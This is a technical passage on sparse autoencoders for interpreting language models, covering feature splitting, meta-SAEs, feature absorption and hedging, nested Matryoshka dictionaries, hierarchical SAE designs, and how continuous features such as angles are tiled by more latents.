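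A less obvious assumption is that a latent's counterpart is a single latent. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, to each, which is barely over the threshold. With three equal parts, the similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so the latent counts as novel even if the small SAE has all three parts. Few of the novel latents in the smallest pair can be like this, because adding such a latent would usually have raised the error, and only 29 of the novel latents raised it. The problem may be greater for larger SAEs, whose latents tend to be more specific.

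Some of the differences between sizes could also be chance, because training starts from random values. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents each that differed only in their random start. They found that 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other. Only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had such a match in the 768-latent one, so size clearly has an effect beyond the randomness of training.

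### Composition

The merging that Bricken and colleagues noticed turned out to be common. Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents in the larger SAE that were each highly similar to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those several latents.

They illustrate this with a network that represents coloured shapes, where any of three colours (red, green and blue) can occur with any of three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it represents a blue square by activating two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination. It needs only one latent for a blue square, but its nine latents contain no information that the six lacked.

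The sparsity penalty still favours the nine latents, for the same reason that it favoured the third element in the two-dimensional example at the beginning. A single latent halfway between the blue and square directions reconstructs a blue square as well as separate blue and square latents do, but with a lower L1 penalty.

Splitting of this kind can use up a great many latents. Twenty colours and thirty shapes need 50 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 600 if each combination does. This can happen even if the colours and shapes are uncorrelated, as long as they occur together. A combined latent replaces two active latents with one, which reduces the average number of active latents most for the pairs that occur most often.

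Some concepts go together because one implies the other. Text about Albert Einstein is also about a scientist, a famous person and a German, so an SAE with a latent for Einstein can activate fewer latents by building those concepts into the Einstein latent's direction. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), an earlier write-up of the second half of the study, gives this explanation. Building general concepts into a specific latent's direction can also lead to feature absorption.

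The training objective can reward splitting even when the data have no finer parts to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Two latents should be the right number, but for every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. In sentences where one of two people gives something to the other, the model represents which name came first, a property with only two values. The SAE spread this property over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no evident theme.

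These examples undermine the conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach a list of true features. If the network's own features are colours and shapes, a nine-latent dictionary is further from that list than a six-latent one. Extra latents may be real refinements, but their presence in a larger dictionary is not evidence of that. The base64 latents seem to be real refinements, since their activity matches a difference in the model's predictions.

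### Taking latents apart

If latents in large SAEs are compositions, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, so its training data includes no text. They used the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction, and the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

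Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Einstein has six meta-latents: science, prominent figures, astronomy, German names and words, electricity and energy, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The earlier write-up says that its examples were slightly cherry-picked, and that the most frequent meta-latent, active for 2% of the latents, has no clear meaning.

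To measure interpretability on a larger sample, the team had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe latents and meta-latents. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was easier because the four wrong answers were random latents, usually about something unrelated. The descriptions "science", "famous people" and "German" are enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for rugby, but not from one for Max Planck. The descriptions of the meta-latents were also based partly on the latents being tested, but each latent contributed little because a meta-latent is active for about 85 latents on average.

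Splitting looks orderly when latents are broken down into meta-latents. The researchers trained another meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" has a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it splits into seven latents. The ones the researchers list all keep the talking meta-latent, and most add others. The latent for "talk" as a noun adds a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "let's talk about" adds one for "let's" and one for introducing a topic. The training procedure may be partly responsible for this pattern, because a concept that has a latent at several sizes appears several times in the training data, which makes the meta-SAE more likely to give it its own meta-latent.

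Meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE. In the SAE with 3,072 latents, the latents closest to the Einstein direction include ones for science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy. Replacing the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the nearest ones from smaller SAEs and retraining its encoder made its reconstruction only slightly worse. This supports the claim that the latents of large SAEs are made of pieces that smaller SAEs already have.

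It also shows a weakness in the division between novel and reconstruction latents. The Einstein direction has a similarity of at most 0.39 with any of those 3,072 latents, so it is novel by the 0.7 rule, yet the meta-SAE decomposes it into familiar parts. Both can be true, because a new combination of old parts may still carry information that the small SAE's reconstruction lacked. We therefore can't treat the number of novel latents as the number of new basic concepts.

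### Does a decomposition show that latents are not atomic?

The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. For the Einstein latent, the unexplained part may be a unit specific to Einstein, further parts excluded by the limit of about four meta-latents, or noise from training the original SAE. The earlier write-up describes Einstein as "greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and leaves open whether the rest can be decomposed. The unexplained part seems to be large for this latent. If its six meta-latents were perpendicular, their reported activations would account for only about 37% of the squared length of its direction.

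The 55% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the 49,152 directions had no structure, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would capture roughly 5% of a given direction. A meta-SAE trained on such directions would capture more, but probably far less than 55%. So the latents are related to one another, but they may not be made of one another.

A commenter on LessWrong, where the write-up appeared, doubted that the result was special to imperfect SAEs. They argued that even an ideal dictionary might be compressible into a smaller, somewhat lossy one if some features were rare enough to drop with little effect on accuracy. The same compression would make the latents of any large SAE look like "merely" compositions of those in a smaller one. The commenter asked for a mathematical statement of the properties the units were supposed to have. One of the researchers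 replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing in it, though he was not sure that such a dictionary was possible or even desirable.

The disagreement is about whether basic features may resemble each other. Under the reply's definition they may not, so the meta-SAE result counts against atomicity almost automatically. But Bricken and colleagues had argued that features with similar effects on the model should have similar directions. A network could treat Einstein as one indivisible item and still store it near physicists and Germans because similar words tend to follow all three. A meta-SAE would find shared parts in that network too. The commenter seems right that compressibility alone doesn't distinguish a composite feature from an atomic one that resembles others.

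Testing whether the network uses the parts separately would distinguish these possibilities. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. The earlier write-up does include a small intervention, in which the researchers tried to edit what GPT-2 small predicts about Tokyo. Switching off the ordinary latent for Tokyo and switching on the one for Paris changed the predicted country, language, continent and currency together. The researchers then rebuilt the Tokyo direction without three of its meta-latents and added one from Paris, for features of Romance-language words. The most likely language became French and the most likely currency became the euro, but the most likely country and continent remained Japan and Asia.

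We would expect this result if the meta-latents were separate parts, but the experiment is weak. Japan was still about 2.7 times as likely as France after the edit, down from roughly 300 times before it. The researchers could produce only four of the 15 possible sets of changes to the four attributes. One of the edits that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-latent for words containing "-us", which has no sensible connection to France. The researchers tested only a few cities and didn't measure how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

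Researchers must also choose the size of a meta-SAE. If it had as many meta-latents as the original SAE has latents, it would learn the same latents again. With fewer, it learns whatever compositions are common enough to be worth a meta-latent. Its training data also differ from an ordinary SAE's, because every decoder direction counts equally, however rarely its latent is active in text. A concept that has split into many latents therefore carries extra weight. The researchers therefore claim only that meta-latents may be more atomic than ordinary latents, and they do not expect that repeatedly training meta-SAEs on meta-SAEs would reach the smallest units.

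## Why does a specific latent silence a general one?

When a broad latent splits into narrower ones, a user can often find the pieces and combine them. For example, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B has separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", which together cover the letter. Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent stays in the dictionary and seems to mean what it did before, but it does not activate on some inputs that contain the concept, and a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

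### A latent for S that misses "short"

The team studied spelling because the right answer is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation vector at the new word's token. To measure how much spelling information the activations contain, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to predict whether the word begins with that letter. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

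For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. There was usually one clear candidate, or at most two. In an SAE at layer 3 with 16,000 latents, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that fall on S words) with recall (the share of S words on which it activates). No SAE did as well as the probes.

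The S latent is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times the S latent's activation on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

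To check that the model uses this component, the researchers switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the letter S and its average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the part of the "short" latent that points along the probe direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So for this word, the first-letter information passes through the "short" latent.

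People usually interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most. This method can't reveal absorption, because it doesn't show where the latent should have been active but wasn't. Someone who used the S latent to monitor for S words would miss "short" without knowing it. The same could happen with a latent for biased or deceptive text.

### What absorption saves

When one feature implies another, the sparsity penalty is lower if the specific latent silences the general one. Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens, and a child feature, such as "short", is present on 2% of tokens and never without the parent. Let their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is $f_1$ on 8% of tokens, $f_1 + f_2$ on 2%, and zero on the rest.

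An SAE with two latents can represent these data perfectly in two ways. It can give each feature its own latent, so that both are active on a child token. Or it can give the child's latent the direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which already includes the parent. That latent can then reconstruct a child token alone, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the parent's latent can stay silent.

| | Parent only (8% of tokens) | Parent and child (2% of tokens) | Average over all tokens |
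|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents, separate | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Active latents, absorbed | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| L1, separate | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| L1, absorbed | 1 | 1.41 | 0.108 |

Both codes have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption for any positive penalty weight. Absorption uses 0.02 fewer active latents per token on average, which equals the frequency of the child.

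The encoder can produce this pattern with a single weighted sum. If the parent's latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$, its activation is 1 on a parent-only token, but 0 on a child token because the two terms cancel. The S latent therefore computes something like "starts with S, and is not the word short". Absorption thus changes the parent's encoder and the child's decoder, but the parent's decoder direction is still exactly $f_1$.

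An SAE need not jump from one code to the other during training. Chanin and colleagues describe a continuous range of codes between them, in which a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1 says how much of the parent's direction the child's latent carries. The reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$. Their calculation lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, and the L1 on a child token is then $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1. If decoder directions must keep length 1, as they usually must in practice, the L1 is

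$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty, so ordinary gradient training can get there gradually.

Shi and colleagues point out that this argument covers only one family of codes, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Training on synthetic data provides some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, researchers generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

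Absorption doesn't depend on an L1 penalty. The team also found it in a BatchTopK SAE, which works like a TopK SAE but fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch of inputs. They set this average to 2 and trained the SAE on data with 12 features. A parent feature was present on 40% of inputs, its child on 60% of those, and each of the ten other features on 15% of inputs, so an average of 2.14 features were active. Absorption removes one active latent whenever the child is present, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, within the limit of 2.

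### When the parent is only partly silent

In the example, both features always have the same strength, so a single latent can carry both in a fixed ratio. When the strength varies, that ratio is sometimes wrong, and the parent's latent has to make up the difference. The researchers tested this by letting the parent's strength vary a little. On an input where both features had strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's latent only 0.22, compared with 1.00 without the child. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent was silent.

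This effect, called partial absorption, also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent, but it is weaker when the child predicts the parent less reliably. When 95% of the child's occurrences came with the parent, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 on tokens with both and 1.00 on tokens with the parent alone.

General latents can also silence specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for this reverse case, in which a dictionary represents, say, apples, bananas and pears with one direction for fruit. Suppose $k$ such children are active together, and each has a part of length $\alpha$ that the shared direction does not cover. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while a single shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. The costs are equal at

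$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* gives. The shared latent is cheaper only if the penalty is above it, because it loses the differences between the fruits. Silencing the parent loses nothing in the simple example above, so it needs no threshold.

### Why a larger dictionary has more holes

A dictionary without a latent for "short" needs its S latent to fire on that word, because no other latent supplies the S direction. If the dictionary has a latent for "short", that latent can include the S direction itself. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each can replace the general latent on some inputs.

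Suppose the parent has five children, each present on 2% of tokens and never together. If every latent is active exactly when its feature is present, each child that gets a latent adds 0.02 to the average number of active latents per token. With absorption, the average stays at 0.10 however many children have latents, but the parent's latent loses a fifth of its original cases to each child's latent. When all five children have latents, the parent's latent has no cases left and the broad concept has split completely, so on this account absorption is partial splitting.

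*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SAEs of different sizes trained on a small language model of children's stories. The SAE with 300 latents has a latent for female words, which is active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. The SAE with 1,000 latents has separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female words is silent on those names.

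### Measuring absorption

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used the first-letter task on hundreds of SAEs. Their procedure for each letter has three steps:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter. The researchers train a classifier that may use only $k$ latents, and raise $k$ as long as each additional latent improves the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splits, such as the one between "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
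2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each latent would harm the model's spelling. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 greater than that of the next latent.

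The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The mean rate was higher in the SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token. Shi and colleagues reported that the highest mean rates were about 0.35. The rate showed no clear trend across layers but differed widely between letters. SAEs that the team trained on two other language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, also showed absorption.

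The measure probably misses many cases. It ignores partial absorption, where the main latent is weakly active, and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer. But the team set the thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the measure counts a false case. The evidence on dictionary size is also fairly narrow because it compares only two sizes on one spelling task.

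Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, as we would expect if these SAEs absorb more. In SAEs with many active latents, the letter latents tended to have high recall and low precision because they were active on too many wrong words. The average F1 score was best at 25 to 50 active latents in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but the best value depended on the letter, and a rare letter such as Z did best with the sparsest SAEs.

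The researchers also tried to make the model give a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with smaller dictionaries. With the best SAEs, the average effect was substantial, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, because switching off a letter's latent does nothing for a word where it was already silent. However, the experiment does not rule out other causes.

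### Hedging in small dictionaries

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption can cause a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into one latent. They call this feature hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction term, not the sparsity penalty.

The parent and child from the earlier example show why, if the SAE has only one latent for both. The cleanest result would be a latent that points along $f_1$ and ignores the child. Suppose that its direction instead tilts towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$, and that its activation is the dot product of this direction with the input. The squared error is then $\sin^2\theta$ on a parent-only token and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on a child token, so the average over all tokens is

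$$0.08 \sin^2\theta + 0.02\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At a small angle, the first term grows with the square of $\theta$, while the second falls by an amount proportional to $\theta$, so a slight tilt always reduces the error. The minimum is where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, at about 13 degrees, and the average error there is 0.0153 instead of 0.02. The tilt slightly increases the error on the 8% of tokens with only the parent, but reduces it much more on the 2% with both.

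At this angle, the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The researchers measured a ratio of about a quarter in a one-latent SAE trained on data where the child was likewise present on a fifth of the parent's occurrences. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the latent is active on the same tokens whether or not it includes the child.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When two features were just more likely to occur together, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty. A strong one prevented this, because the mixed latent is also active on some tokens that contain only the second feature, which adds to the penalty. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and no L1 penalty prevented this. When the features were independent, the latent contained only the first, but the decoder's offsets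 contained the missing feature at its average strength. A full-sized SAE recovered the correlated features as long as neither implied the other.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the hedging study uses an indirect test. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from it. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training, then compared the original latents' decoder directions with those in a copy trained for equally long without the addition. They measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

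The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far greater in the small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero in the largest. Sparsity had a much weaker effect. In one example, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets, among other things. The "rel" latent appears to be a parent that had included part of its child's direction and lost it when the child got its own latent.

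Shi and colleagues question whether a mixed latent is always an error. A network can itself store correlated features mixed together, and a dictionary that copies this mixture would describe the network correctly, even if it does not match a person's list of separate concepts. The one-latent experiments avoid this problem because the researchers created the features. The measurements on Gemma do not avoid it, because they show that the latents change as the dictionary grows but not which version is closer to what the model uses.

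### Nested dictionaries

A small dictionary keeps its general latents active but mixes other features into them. A large dictionary can hold cleaner latents, but its general ones fail to fire on some inputs they should cover. Bussmann and colleagues tried to combine the advantages by training dictionaries of several sizes at once inside one SAE. They named the design after Matryoshka dolls, which nest inside each other.

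The latents have a fixed order. Training chooses a list $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, and for each size $m$ it rebuilds the input from only the first $m$ latents. The errors of all these partial reconstructions count towards the loss:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|^2$$

There is also a small term to keep latents from dying. For Gemma 2 2B, the five reconstructions used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five, so they have to describe the input reasonably well by themselves. The last latents take part in only one, so they can specialise.

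With nesting, absorption increases reconstruction error. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's latent is in a later one. If the parent's latent is silent on child tokens, the first group cannot represent them, and its squared error there is 2 instead of 1. Averaged over all tokens, the first group's error doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The child's latent can't reduce this error because it is not in the group.

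On synthetic data with a tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stayed silent when their child features were present, while a nested SAE recovered the tree almost exactly. On the children's stories, a nested SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent that fired on female names without exceptions.

The team then compared nested SAEs with several other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The two SAEs had about the same automated interpretability score.

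Nesting made the reconstructions slightly less accurate. At the same sparsity, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations in the model, the nested SAEs harmed its predictions about as little as the others did, at least with larger numbers of active latents. Training with five sizes took about 50% longer. On small models trained only to play chess or Othello, nesting made no significant difference, though it did somewhat worse with 150 or more active latents.

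Nested latents were also less composite. Meta-SAEs trained on the decoder directions of the team's largest SAEs explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's directions but only 42% in a nested one's. The gap widened as the dictionaries grew. Since 42% is still considerable shared structure, nesting reduces the overlap between latents but doesn't remove it.

### Why the inner levels hedge

The first group of a nested SAE is a small dictionary that must produce its own reconstruction, so we expect it to hedge. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simple case in their hedging study. They created one parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's occurrences. The inner level contained a single latent. When that latent learned only from the inner reconstruction, its encoder included a positive amount of each child. In an ordinary SAE,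 absorption gave the parent's encoder a negative amount of each child.

The two errors have opposite signs, so they can cancel. The researchers multiplied the loss at each size $m$ by a weight $\beta_m$. A weight of 0 on the inner level gives an ordinary SAE, and a very large weight gives the SAE that hedges. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE recovered the four features almost perfectly.

On Gemma 2 2B, they used five sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each level a fixed fraction of the next larger level's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level about a third of the full dictionary's weight, kept absorption low and did better than either an ordinary or an equally weighted nested SAE on several tests, including how many latents share a concept and how well a single latent predicts a known property. But heavier inner levels did better on a test of removing an unwanted association,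 such as the one between nurses and women, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried weighting the levels, in proportion to the number of latents each one adds. This version harmed the model's predictions less than the equally weighted one, but it showed more absorption and was worse at removing unwanted associations. Both groups found a trade-off between the levels but disagreed on the best balance, partly because they prioritized different measures. A single weight per level probably can't be ideal, since the right balance depends on how often each parent's children occur. In one case in the hedging study, no single weight corrects all the latents.

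### Several sizes in one dictionary

With ordinary SAEs, someone who wants both broad and narrow latents has to train several dictionaries and match their latents afterwards. The matches are uncertain, because a latent that fires on female words in one dictionary may miss some of those words in the next. In a nested dictionary, each latent has the same decoder direction and the same activations at every size that includes it, so the user can choose the size after training, and a larger size only adds latents.

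Each size inside a nested SAE is a slightly worse dictionary than an SAE trained for that size alone. Bussmann's team trained a nested SAE with five sizes from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, and five separate BatchTopK SAEs with the same sizes and numbers of active latents. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance at every size. The nested SAE also harmed the model's predictions more than the separate SAEs did when only its first groups of latents were in use, but the difference shrank as the team added later groups.

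The user still chooses the group sizes. Compared with five levels, three gave better predictions but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse predictions and interpretability. Drawing the sizes at random for each training batch worked about as well as keeping them fixed. If language models had a few natural levels of generality, some boundaries might work clearly better than others, but these tests were not precise enough to rule that out. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that nesting imposes a hierarchy from outside and does not show that the model uses one. A latent in the first group is general because it has to help rebuild many inputs with few other latents, but it need not be a basic unit of the model's computation.

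### Other ways to build in a hierarchy

Several other designs try to keep general and specific latents active together. A matching-pursuit SAE finds the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This restores some of the competition between elements that occurs in image sparse coding but not in an ordinary SAE encoder. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions earlier work in which an encoder of this type recovered hierarchical structure in synthetic data that ordinary SAEs missed.

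A hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) instead has a top level of general latents, each with its own small SAE for more specific ones. A specific latent can be active only if its parent is. The more recent *Tree SAE* (2026) also learns a hierarchy during training.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six SAE designs, including a matching-pursuit SAE, an H-SAE and two kinds of nested SAE, on activations from three models that process images. For every design except the H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, they linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was. They then checked whether the linked latents behaved like parents and children.

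They expected a parent to be at least as active as its child on average, since evidence for a tennis racket is also evidence for tennis. They also expected the two to rise and fall together. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the linked latents had sensibly related meanings, but when both were active, a stronger child tended to go with a weaker parent. The researchers call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption in the synthetic data. The nested SAEs reduced hard absorption, in which the parent is completely silent, but still had soft absorption.

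Of the two nested designs, one nests dictionary sizes, as Bussmann's team did, and learned mostly abstract latents with no clear order from general to specific. The other nests the number of active latents, so that the strongest few must rebuild the input, then a larger number, and so on. It was the only design with a deep hierarchy, with 1,147 latents at the third level or below, compared with 80 for the ordinary SAE. One of its bird groups divides chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs, but the group also includes angels.

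The H-SAE satisfied the rule about parents and children by construction, but the strengths of parent and child were still poorly related. Many of its supposed children were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy on two of the three image models and a single group on the third. This may be because subtracting one latent's contribution leaves little for a latent with a similar direction to match, so the SAE rarely activates a general latent and a similar specific one on the same image.

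These results don't directly contradict the gains Bussmann and colleagues found on text, because the data here were images and two of the three models supplied only one summary vector per image. The linking method also selects pairs in which the parent is usually active, so it leaves out the worst cases of hard absorption. But soft absorption appeared across designs and image models, which suggests that rearranging the latents may not be enough. Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity constraint itself, arguing that a less sparse SAE whose parents and children are active together could be more useful than a sparser one without that structure.

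## Why does it pay to cover a continuous quantity with more and more latents?

Absorption involves concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether a word begins with S. Quantities such as the angle of an edge vary continuously, and a larger dictionary can always cover them with more closely spaced latents. How much this helps depends on the kind of code.

The simplest model of a continuous quantity is a circle. Each data point is $x = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle, and every angle is equally common. The orientation of an edge with one light side and one dark side fits this model, because the edge looks the same again only after a full turn.

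### Two filters cover every angle in a linear code

In a linear code, each filter outputs its overlap with the image, and no penalty pushes the outputs towards zero. Freeman and Adelson (1991) showed in *The design and use of steerable filters* that such a code can produce the output of a filter at any angle as a weighted sum of the outputs of a few fixed filters.

Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, give an example with just two. The slope of a round blob of brightness in the direction $\theta_0$ is an edge filter, light on one side and dark on the other. Its strength around the centre varies as $\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$, and

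$$\cos(\theta - \theta_0) = \cos\theta_0 \cos\theta + \sin\theta_0 \cos(\theta - 90^\circ)$$

The right-hand side contains only the filters at 0° and 90°, so we can get the output of a filter at 30° by adding 0.87 times the 0° filter's output to 0.5 times the 90° filter's output.

The narrower the range of angles each filter responds to, the more filters are needed to interpolate the response at any angle. The minimum is the number of frequencies in the filter's angular profile, counting positive and negative frequencies separately. The profile $\cos\theta$ has two, and the narrower $\cos^3\theta$ has four because it combines $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 3\theta$. Once a linear code has enough filters, more filters add no information because their outputs can be computed from the existing ones. Simoncelli and colleagues explicitly aim to interpolate from a finite set of filters instead of using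 an endless set in which each has a slightly different angle.

They call a code with this property shiftable, and they apply the idea to position and scale as well as angle. Shiftability is one reason to make a linear code overcomplete. Standard wavelet codes for images have exactly as many coefficients as the image has samples. In one demonstration, the signal was identical to a wavelet in the code, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When the researchers moved the signal by one sample, its energy spread over many coefficients at several scales. Extra coefficients prevent this, but only a limited number are useful. No code can be exactly shiftable in both position and scale if it also reduces the number of samples in both.

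### Why a sparse code gains from more

With only two filters, a sparse code has to use both at almost every angle. An SAE needs four latents to replace those two filters, because its activations can't be negative. Adding more latents lowers the loss, and on a circle we can calculate by how much.

Place $N$ latents with directions of length 1 evenly around the circle, so that neighbours are $\delta = 2\pi/N$ apart. The exact reconstruction with the lowest L1 uses the two latents on either side of the data point. If the point lies at an angle $\varphi$ beyond the first of them, the two activations are

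$$a = \frac{\sin(\delta - \varphi)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}$$

Their sum is 1 when the point coincides with a latent and rises to $1/\cos(\pi/N)$ halfway between two latents. Its average over the circle is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N} \approx 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}$$

A code could also use only the nearest latent and accept some error. If that latent is at an angle $\psi$ from the point, the best activation is $\cos\psi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\psi$.

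| Latents on the circle | Mean L1, exact reconstruction | Share of the circle on which each latent is active | Mean squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 1/2 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1/4 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1/12 | 0.006 |

The second and third columns describe the exact code. The amount by which the L1 exceeds 1 and the one-latent error both shrink roughly as $1/N^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts each by about three quarters.

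Tiling helps in a slightly different way if the penalty counts active latents. An exact reconstruction uses two latents at almost every angle, however many there are, so finer tiling doesn't reduce its penalty. Finer tiling helps only if it makes the second latent unnecessary. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, a second one is worthwhile only where the error with one would exceed 0.1, which never happens with ten or more latents on the circle.

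Additional latents reduce the loss much less than the first few do. With an L1 weight of 0.1, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no latents for the circle, 0.127 with four latents and 0.101 with 24.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from such a circle. The circle is an example of a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a continuous shape in a few dimensions of activation space. As they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 and 24, each latent became active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents covered the circle.

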